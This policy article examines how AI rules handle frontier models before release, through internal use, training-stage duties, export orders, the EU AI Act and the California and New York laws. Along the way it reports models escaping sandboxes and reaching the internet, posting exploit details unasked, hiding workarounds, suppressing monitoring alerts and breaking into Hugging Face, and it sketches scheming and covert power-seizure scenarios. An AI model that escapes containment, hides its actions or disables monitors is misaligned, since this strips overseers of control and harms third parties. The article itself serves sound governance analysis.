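# AI risks before release: development, internal use and export outside market-based rules

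## What market-based AI rules cover and what happens before they apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Much of the law on these models is modelled on product safety law. The duties in a market-based rule begin when a company sells, releases or supplies a product in a particular market. The European Union calls this "placing on the market", which for AI means first making a system or model available on the Union market. By then the model may have existed for months, and its developer may already have used it for serious work. The developer can also supply the same model to customers in countries where the rule does not apply. Harm can arise in either situation without any market-based duty applying.

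### From the training run to foreign customers

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, is a good example because Anthropic documented it closely but declined to offer it to the general public. The first stage was a training run, which set the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or copy it. In the later phases of training, the model attempts tasks on computers and receives a score for each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an automated review of several hundred thousand records of such training. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. In about 0.01% of episodes, it succeeded, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it shortcut the assigned task.

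Early signs of strong capability worried the company, so it added a new step before internal release. It kept the first deployable version out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. Security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

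*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. "Internal use" means the same. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and generating value. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic, for example, kept adjusting the training of Mythos Preview while its staff worked with earlier versions. During that period the company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with those earlier versions. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use.

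On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give access to a limited set of partners, organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. A market-based rule can start to apply at this stage. The test in EU product law is whether there has been a first supply for distribution or use on the Union market. A supply can count even if nobody pays, so access for a few partners may be enough if one of them is in the Union. General release would remove the doubt. The partner programme came six weeks after internal release, which is a short gap by some standards. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was in internal use for six months before its public release. A company may also keep a model to itself for the whole of its working life.

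Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Three days later it disabled access to both, after the US government ordered it to suspend use by anyone who was not a US national. No export control had previously applied to either model, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government did not publish the order, but Just Security thinks the most likely basis is a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department send an "is-informed letter", which tells a named company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". The department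 had lifted the restrictions by 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Whether an export control applies depends on who receives a technology and where. It can apply to a model that is on sale, in limited testing or still inside the company.

### Why product law waits for the sale

For ordinary goods, it makes sense to apply rules only once a product is offered to customers, because inspectors can then find it, test it and identify who is responsible for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), which explain the Union's general law on consumer products, set out duties for manufacturers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. National authorities check goods on the market, warn one another about dangerous ones and may fine the businesses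 at fault. The guidelines also judge safety by normal or reasonably foreseeable use. They focus on dangers to customers, such as a faulty toaster, and hardly cover prototypes that never leave the workshop.

Something a company makes for itself therefore falls outside the usual trigger. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a guide for the nonwoven-fabrics industry, reproduces the standard EU wording, under which a product made for one's own use has not been placed on the market unless the specific law for that product covers own use. The EU AI Act has a second trigger, putting into service, which means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer (the organisation that uses it) or for the provider's own use in the Union. Pistillo considers it an open question how far this second trigger covers a frontier company's internal models.

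Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation inherited three assumptions from product law: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market. The first two don't fit frontier models well. When staff use a model to write the code for its successor, they are developing and deploying at the same time. Internal versions can also be more dangerous than released ones, since companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or launch training runs. Authorities also lack the usual warnings about a bad product, because customers aren't there to complain and independent researchers and competitors don't examine the system.

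Legislators can choose to regulate a product before it is sold, and they have done so for other hazards. Stix and colleagues reviewed American rules on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides and found permits or licences that apply before marketing. For instance, a chemical manufacturer that wants to try a new substance on a test market must show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep within stated limits on the quantity and the number of people exposed. The equivalent for AI would be a development-stage control, meaning a legal duty or limit that applies during training, testing or internal use, before any release.

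### What can go wrong before release

The most familiar danger is theft of a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a product recall cannot retrieve the copy. An unreleased model may be the best target because it may be more capable than anything on sale. Kwon and Casper list the defences it would need, including isolated development environments, hardware that blocks the removal of weights, and monitoring of insiders. These defences all cost money and slow the work, so companies in a race have reason to skimp on them.

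Tests can also affect people who have no part in them. In one trial, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, and then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, where anyone who found them could have read how to repeat the exploit. Anthropic notes that the secured computer was separate from the one holding the model's weights, so the model had not fully escaped.

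Insiders can misuse an AI system without breaking in. Stix and colleagues treat theft and insider misuse as outside their scope, but they briefly mention an employee who uses an internal system for private ends, or who tampers with training data so that a hidden flaw passes from one generation of models to the next. Internal access makes such misuse easier than it would be for a customer, because an employee with the right permissions can rewrite the standing instructions that govern a system's behaviour, while a customer usually gets a metered and logged connection.

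The report gives most of its attention to two less familiar risks. One is that AI research could outrun the people who check it. The authors illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power a given result requires. They take an estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year, so that after *t* years it stands at 3^*t* times its starting level. Now suppose a company puts an internal system to work on AI research and the yearly factor rises from 3 to 9. Efficiency then grows as 9^*t*, and because the square root of 9 is 3, the company makes a former year's progress in six months. (The authors call this a tripling of the rate of progress. In terms of speed it is a doubling. A threefold speed-up would mean a yearly factor of 27, and would shrink the year to four months.)

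The better system then takes over the research and produces a still better one, and the cycle repeats. Each time, people have less time to test the new system before it starts shaping its successor. The speed of this cycle is uncertain because the calculation assumes the acceleration and holds it constant. But companies do watch for something like it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at compressing two years of progress into one, which is the same doubling. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but it was less confident than for any earlier model.

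Checks can also fall short at ordinary speeds. Anthropic found afterwards that its 24-hour window had led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that its automated tests could not easily reproduce the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared.

Stix and colleagues also describe a version in which the system doing the research hides goals its developers never intended, which researchers call scheming. In their example, a company tells a system to improve AI research, but ethics reviews and human objections slow it down. Whenever the system quietly works around one of them, it gets better results, so training rewards the workaround. Over time, it learns to routinely seek resources and avoid oversight. It might then alter the tools that monitor it or sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview is evidence only for the first step. It worked around restrictions,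 and earlier versions occasionally tried to conceal having done so, but Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no separate hidden aim.

The other risk is that a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI systems could gain power in secret, even if the systems don't misbehave. The argument starts from the possibility that better software alone could produce rapid progress. A company would then need no new data centres, and outsiders who track chip purchases or electricity demand would notice nothing. If its internal systems came to surpass the best human experts at hacking, persuasion and military planning, an executive and some trusted researchers could use them to gain wealth and political leverage. In the extreme case, they could seize control of a government with far fewer accomplices than past coups have needed. Regulators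 working at human speed might learn of it too late.

This is the most speculative item on the list, and the scenario is openly hypothetical. Its secrecy depends heavily on the software-only premise. If faster research also requires many more chips, outsiders will be able to see the buying and building. Even then, they can learn what an internal model can do only if someone inside tells them.

### Why export is a separate problem

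A company that exports a finished model may be obeying strict rules at home, but those rules may give people in other countries no protection. EU product law, for example, does not prohibit manufacturers from making goods to another country's requirements, provided nobody places them on the EU market.

Market-based rules can lead to an export double standard, in which a state bans or restricts a product at home but allows its export. For example, a government might ban a pesticide on its own farms because it poisons farm workers, while a factory in the same country keeps shipping it to farmers overseas. One remedy is prior informed consent, which allows a listed hazard to be exported only in line with the importing state's informed decision. Treaties on chemicals and waste have adopted this procedure.

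The comparison with pesticides is useful because it shows that when a law controls a hazard according to where it is sold, factories keep making it and sell it where the ban doesn't apply. Pesticides also have a long trade history to learn from, while export rules for AI models have very little. The parallel is inexact in places. Pesticides pass through customs, but model weights can cross a border as a file, and a foreign customer can use a model remotely without receiving the weights. The American order of June 2026 was also the reverse of the pesticide case, since it restricted foreigners and did not address use by Americans.

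### The enforceability test

Legislators could answer all of this by writing duties that begin earlier or reach further. Whether an authority could enforce them is another matter, and five questions help to settle it:

1. Can the authority know who is covered?
2. Does an observable event start the duty?
3. Can someone other than the company check its claims?
4. Can the authority stop or punish a breach?
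5. Could the activity move out of reach?

An ordinary sale does well on all five. The seller has to make itself known in order to sell, the offer is visible, an inspector can buy a sample, and the authority can fine the seller or order a recall. Moving the factory abroad does little to help the seller avoid the rules, because the goods must still enter the market where the customers are.

Laws are hard to apply to internal use from the start. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To show that a law covers a company, an authority may need to know how much computing power the company used in training or what its model can do, but it often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A register of developers would help authorities identify the companies but would not reveal which models they run.

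The event that triggers the duty is just as hard to define, because a company can gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without any launch date. A legislator could tie the duty to what the system does, such as work the company depends on, but the authority would then rely on the company's own description. A numerical limit, for example on the total computing power used to run the model, is easier to verify but may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

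An outside inspector needs the underlying test data or access to the system, not just a summary, along with the expertise to interpret either one and safeguards for trade secrets. The penalties Kwon and Casper mention are fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a bar on outside release until the company complies. The bar on release works by denying access to the market, so it would have little effect on a company content to keep its best model to itself. All three penalties also depend on someone detecting the breach, and for internal systems that may have to be an employee willing to report it.

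How easily a developer can move its work to avoid rules depends on the stage. A training run ties up a large data centre and is hard to relocate halfway through, although the company can choose another country for the next one. Finished weights are much easier to move. A developer that faces limits on internal use in one place could run the same model on machines elsewhere, and its staff could keep using it without moving themselves.

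## European law on models used only inside a company

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Whether it covers a model that stays with its developer depends on a few definitions taken from product law, and the answer can differ between models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and an AI system is a model plus whatever lets it do something, such as an interface, tools, permissions and hardware.

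### The text of the Act

Article 2(1)(a) applies the AI Act to providers that place AI systems on the Union market or put them into service there. For general-purpose AI models, it lists only placing on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first supply on the Union market, and Article 3(10) requires that supply to be part of a commercial activity. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes the provider's own use of a system in the Union for the purpose the provider intends.

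The EU AI Act mentions own use only in its definition of "putting into service", which applies to AI systems rather than models. Based on the Act's definitions alone, it could cover a system used only inside a company but not the model within that system until the model is released.

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, however, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls this a legal fiction, since the company may not have offered the model to anyone. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

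Under an exception in the same recital, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Most of the legal argument about internal models is about how far this exception limits the fiction.

### Four ways to bring internal use within the Act

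The fullest analysis, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against the obvious objections.

The most direct reading of the Act that covers internal use relies on the term "putting into service". The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available. A company that gives its own staff in the Union access to an AI system has then supplied it for its own use. If the company built the system for its staff, internal use is also the intended purpose. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company, and foreign developers count as providers. An American developer that opened an internal coding tool to its staff in Paris would therefore be covered. It is less clear what "in the Union" requires, for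 instance if the staff are in Paris but the servers are in Texas.

Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a model on the market, which would require a broad reading of "commercial activity". The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation includes use in the trader's own business. If the same holds for AI, a company could place a model on the market by making it available to its own employees. Pistillo doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between the Act's two triggers. The deforestation regulation can also support the opposite conclusion, because it shows that legislators who wanted to include a trader's own use said so explicitly, as they did in the AI Act for systems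 but not for models.

Article 2(1)(b) separately covers deployers located in the Union, and a developer can be the deployer of its own system. The provision applies wherever the system was built, so the Act could cover a tool from a company's American headquarters if the company's European staff use it.

Article 2(1)(c) goes further, covering providers and deployers outside the Union if the output of their system is used inside it. Pistillo's example is a foreign company that runs an automated AI researcher abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who use them. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI companies, notes that legislators included this provision partly to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. The wording is much broader than that purpose. The Commission has since said, in guidelines on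 transparency, that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of an output in the Union should not be enough on its own for the Act to apply. Deliberately sending results to a European laboratory for use there would still seem to be enough.

There is a fairly strong case that the Act covers internal systems when people in the Union use them, but coverage may bring few duties. The Act's heaviest requirements for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and start in December 2027 at the earliest. A tool that writes code or runs experiments for its developer would often fall outside those categories. The duties aimed at the dangers of frontier models are in the rules on general-purpose models, so they apply only if the Act covers the model as well as the system.

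### The objection that models must reach the market

One objection to applying the EU AI Act to general-purpose models used only inside a company is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing such models on the market. Article 3(63) supports this objection because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

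Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even if only the developer's own staff use it. A frontier model is of little use to its developer as a bare file of weights. To automate research, it needs access to code, computing power and other tools, and connecting it to these creates an AI system. Only a model that the company never built into a working system would fall outside the rule.

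Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were exempt, the Act would cover internal systems built on narrower models but not the ones most likely to cause widespread harm. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted that, although Pistillo concedes that the Act's duties for general-purpose models are in some ways lighter than those for systems.

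The reply works only if the exception in Recital 97 does not apply. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not answer it. The memorandum also says the Commission's guidelines list use in "internal processes" as an example of market placement, but it omits the condition attached to that example. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, internal use counts as market placement if the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union.

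Even with that condition, the Commission's position supports the argument that the Act covers models used only inside a company, because the Commission accepts that a company can place a model on the market without releasing it. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

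Much then depends on what counts as "essential". A model that writes most of a company's code is probably essential to its products, while one that staff occasionally use to summarise meetings is not. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. A research model is harder to classify because it may contribute nothing to the products now on sale but be indispensable to the next one, and the recital does not specify whether future products count.

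A company could also challenge the legal fiction in Recital 97 itself, arguing that a recital cannot add a trigger that the article leaves out. Pistillo relies on a similar principle elsewhere, rejecting a loose phrase in Recital 109 because it conflicts with Article 2(6). The counterargument is that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. That is plausible, but it is a weaker basis for covering internal models than an article that named them.

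### Exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes any system or model that a company built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose". A developer might invoke this exclusion for an automated AI researcher. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the company must have both built and used the model for scientific research alone. Recital 25 keeps other systems within the Act even if someone uses them for research. It also treats product-oriented research separately, and that category would include research aimed at a better commercial model.

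The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or improve its manufacture is a separate category, and may happen in a pilot plant or at full production scale. For AI, this suggests asking about the research's scale and purpose. One likely example of scientific research is a "model organism", a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the failure in a contained setting. Another is a model trained for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Research on a training method that fixes weaknesses in current products would be product-oriented.

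Neither test is very reliable. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale. About 3,000 people signed the paper announcing one of the Large Hadron Collider's discoveries. EU data protection law also treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is hard to establish too, because a general finding about how networks learn may be used in the next commercial model. A company could reasonably argue for a broader exclusion than Pistillo allows, but the word "sole" would still weaken its case if the same model also helped with product work.

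Article 2(8) is a stronger objection to applying the Act to internal use. It excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo sees no conflict, because a company can put a system into service internally. On this view, the exclusion ends when staff start using the system for its intended work, even if customers don't have it yet. Recital 25, under which the Act's duties still apply once a system is put into service as a result of such research, supports this reading.

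This settles the order of events in principle, but in practice testing and use overlap, as they did with Mythos Preview. Pistillo leaves open exactly which activities the exclusion covers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, more firmly places the main training run and later refinement outside the Act. If so, the Act would not cover an accident during training or a pre-deployment test, even on a broad reading.

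The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But Article 60's detailed rules for such tests apply to high-risk systems and are written for planned trials with an approved protocol and, usually, consenting participants, so they fit poorly when a laboratory test unintentionally reaches the internet.

The argument that European law covers a model used only inside a company is strongest when the model is general-purpose, runs in a working tool, serves staff in the Union and supports products the company sells. It is weakest when the model is still in testing, or when staff use it only outside Europe for work no product depends on.

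In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the Act. The warning came in September, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played the broadest confirmed role in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act's text supports the warning, but it does not support assuming that every internal model is covered.

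### Duties that begin before release

When the Act already covers a model, usually because its provider is going to release it, some duties also apply during development. These duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for models that are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance, agree to assess risk along the "entire model lifecycle". According to the compliance vendor Dastra, the Commission considers that lifecycle to begin with the pre-training run, the first stage in which a model learns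 from large amounts of data.

Pistillo points to a particularly demanding commitment in the Code, under which signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This could in principle stop a dangerous training run halfway through, but signatories set their own risk tiers and decide what is acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there. Changes such as added computing power or new tools can require a new assessment, but the company judges whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier conclusions. Many small changes could therefore make a system much more capable without any one of them triggering a review.

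Regulators may hear about a model earlier through Article 52. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under the Commission's FAQ, a company must give notice within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Companies plan large runs in advance, so they may know this before training starts. For example, a data centre that performs 10^20 useful operations a second would reach the threshold in 10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the company approved the run a month before training started, it knew then that the model would pass the threshold, and on the Commission's wording the two weeks could expire before training began.

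PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated computation and the method behind it. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The notice may not cover every large training run. It is most reliable for models headed to market, which regulators would eventually hear about anyway. The same FAQ describes the notice as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market", and the Act defines a provider of a model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. A company that intends to keep a model to itself could therefore argue that it does not have to give notice, unless using the model internally counts as placing it on the market.

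Capable models can also fall below the threshold. Slaughter and May point to distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows the model exists.

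### What regulators can see

The Code calls for two very different documents. One, the Safety and Security Model Report, describes a particular model's capabilities and contains detailed evaluation results. It also covers how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. A regulator could learn a good deal from this report about automated research inside the company.

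The other is the Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how the company manages risk. It need not reveal what any internal model can do. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report is due when a company places a model on the market, so for an internal model regulators mainly see the framework and, if something goes wrong, an incident report.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the legal fiction in Recital 97, which Kwon and Casper also accept. If an internal model counts as placed on the market once the company starts using it, the detailed report should arguably be due then too. A regulator who wanted early information could make this argument, but a company that disagreed would have little reason to volunteer the report, and the regulator might not know the model existed.

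The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Dastra. A month after the Commission gained this power, Slaughter and May still considered many of the questions most important to providers unclear.

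*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July. It left the scope provisions and definitions discussed here unchanged but changed who supervises some internal systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI, has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus extended this authority to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group, and to deployers within that group. An internal tool built on the developer's own model fits this description well. For such systems, the AI Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act, it must agree or explain its refusal within four months.

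A single supervisor for both the model and the tool can see the whole arrangement, but it can use the new powers only to enforce duties already in the Act.

### An accident with an unreleased research model

Suppose a developer sells chatbots in Europe and also has an unreleased research model, trained using compute above the systemic-risk threshold. The research model breaks out of a restricted computing environment, enters another company's servers and destroys valuable data. Does the developer have to report this under the Act?

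The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes the narrow view of a similar case. Article 55 requires incident reports, but the article's author considers that the duty begins only with market placement and so may miss an internal research model. On Pistillo's reading, the company would first have to establish what the model was doing. The outcomes would be roughly these:

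| Position of the research model | Is it covered? | Report due under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| In testing only, with no plan to release it | Probably not, because of Article 2(8) | None |
| Built and used solely for scientific research | No, because of Article 2(6) | None |
| In a working tool for staff in the Union, on work essential to the company's products | Probably, through Recital 97 | To the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
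| In the same tool, on work that products do not depend on | Probably not, unless the use affects people's rights | Probably none |
| In a tool used only outside the Union | Uncertain | Depends on whether its use still counts as placement on the Union market |
| An early version of a model that the company will release in the Union | Probably, through the lifecycle duties | To the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

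On the narrow view, only the case in the last row, where a release is planned, could lead to a report. The legal consequences of an accident could then depend on whether the developer meant to sell the model later, even though the harm to the company that lost its data would be the same. A developer could also drop its release plans after the accident and argue that it no longer had to report.

The rights condition creates another timing problem. If the destroyed data included personal records, the developer could hardly claim that its model had not affected people's rights. But the recital concerns the effects of using the model for an internal process, and the break-in was not part of that process. Even if a regulator counted the break-in as an effect of that use, the developer might have had no reason to think the model was covered until the damage occurred.

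Having staff in Europe, or outputs used there, could bring an internal research tool within the Act as a system under Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c). That would not necessarily create a duty under Article 55, which applies to the provider of a covered model. Article 60 requires reports of serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, but it applies to high-risk systems in approved real-world trials. A general research tool that escaped from a test would not normally qualify.

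The damage must also amount to a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Destroying valuable data may be serious harm to property. Copying source code while leaving everything in working order is harder to fit within the definition. The Code of Practice is clearer because its reporting commitment extends to serious cybersecurity breaches, but it applies only if the company has signed it and the model is within the Act.

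## American laws and bills on internal use

Two American states explicitly regulate internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law, and much of the wording is now identical. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

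California and New York both require companies to write down how they manage the worst risks, follow what they have written, and report some of it to the state. Neither state requires a company to get approval for a model.

### Which developers the state laws cover

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer qualifies once it starts a run intended to exceed that threshold, so the law applies before any sale. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a data centre that passes the EU's in 28 hours would take about eleven and a half days to reach California's.

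The definition of a frontier model is narrower, because it refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computation. On a literal reading, a company's first very large model becomes a frontier model only when its training run passes the threshold. If an accident happened on the fifth day of the run, before it passes the threshold, the developer would be covered but the model would not yet be.

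Most of the duties on internal use apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing could train a frontier model and use it internally for years without counting as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. The revenue threshold makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could matter for a company that plans to automate its research before selling products.

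### Frameworks, reviews and confidential summaries

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

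Several required parts of the framework concern models that nobody outside the company can use. The company must describe how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

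Neither law defines "extensively". As Kwon and Casper point out, the word could refer to how long or how heavily staff use the model, how closely it is tied into other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. In practice, the company chooses the definition, and the state can hold the company to it. If a company's framework says that extensive use begins when half the engineers use a model every day, a team of twenty running an automated researcher around the clock would not trigger the review.

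Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Developers must publish a transparency report, with the results of risk assessments, only when they make a model available to a third party. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing does not trigger this requirement.

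The main differences between the two laws, based on the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
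| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | None |
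| Maximum penalty for a missed report or a breach of the company's framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### Incidents that nobody has to report

New York's deadline is much tighter than California's, but both laws define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm also counts when it results from a catastrophic risk materializing. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

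So if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, neither law would require the company to report the theft as an incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test, also fell outside the definition. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold. Judging by the law's wording, this is probably because no injuries were reported and no reported loss came near a billion dollars. Only the deception category could plausibly have applied, and it requires deception aimed at the developer.

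A later discovery at OpenAI comes closer. According to a lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have to report this to the state only if the agents had used deception and the episode showed a material rise in catastrophic risk. OpenAI judges both points first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

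### Three gaps in coverage

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill, and found three gaps in all of them. Terms such as "extensively" leave it unclear which internal systems the rules cover. The rules rely on assessments at fixed points, although internal systems change all the time. Regulators can't find out for themselves what systems exist.

As under the EU's Code of Practice, a series of small changes can escape review. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. If the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. The company can also adapt one assessed system into several versions for different jobs, which then develop separately.

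Three months is also much longer than some models spend in internal use. Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

New York's registration rule partly closes the information gap. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even in part, in the state. The office will publish a list of those who have filed. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the law does not require a list of models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company covered. The act does not cover a developer that keeps all its work on a model out of New York.

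The New York office can write rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to ask for a list of internal models or to define "extensively". SB 53 grants no equivalent general power. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's main definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify that they are.

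For now, regulators depend on employees to report internal activity that regulators cannot see. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people in the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

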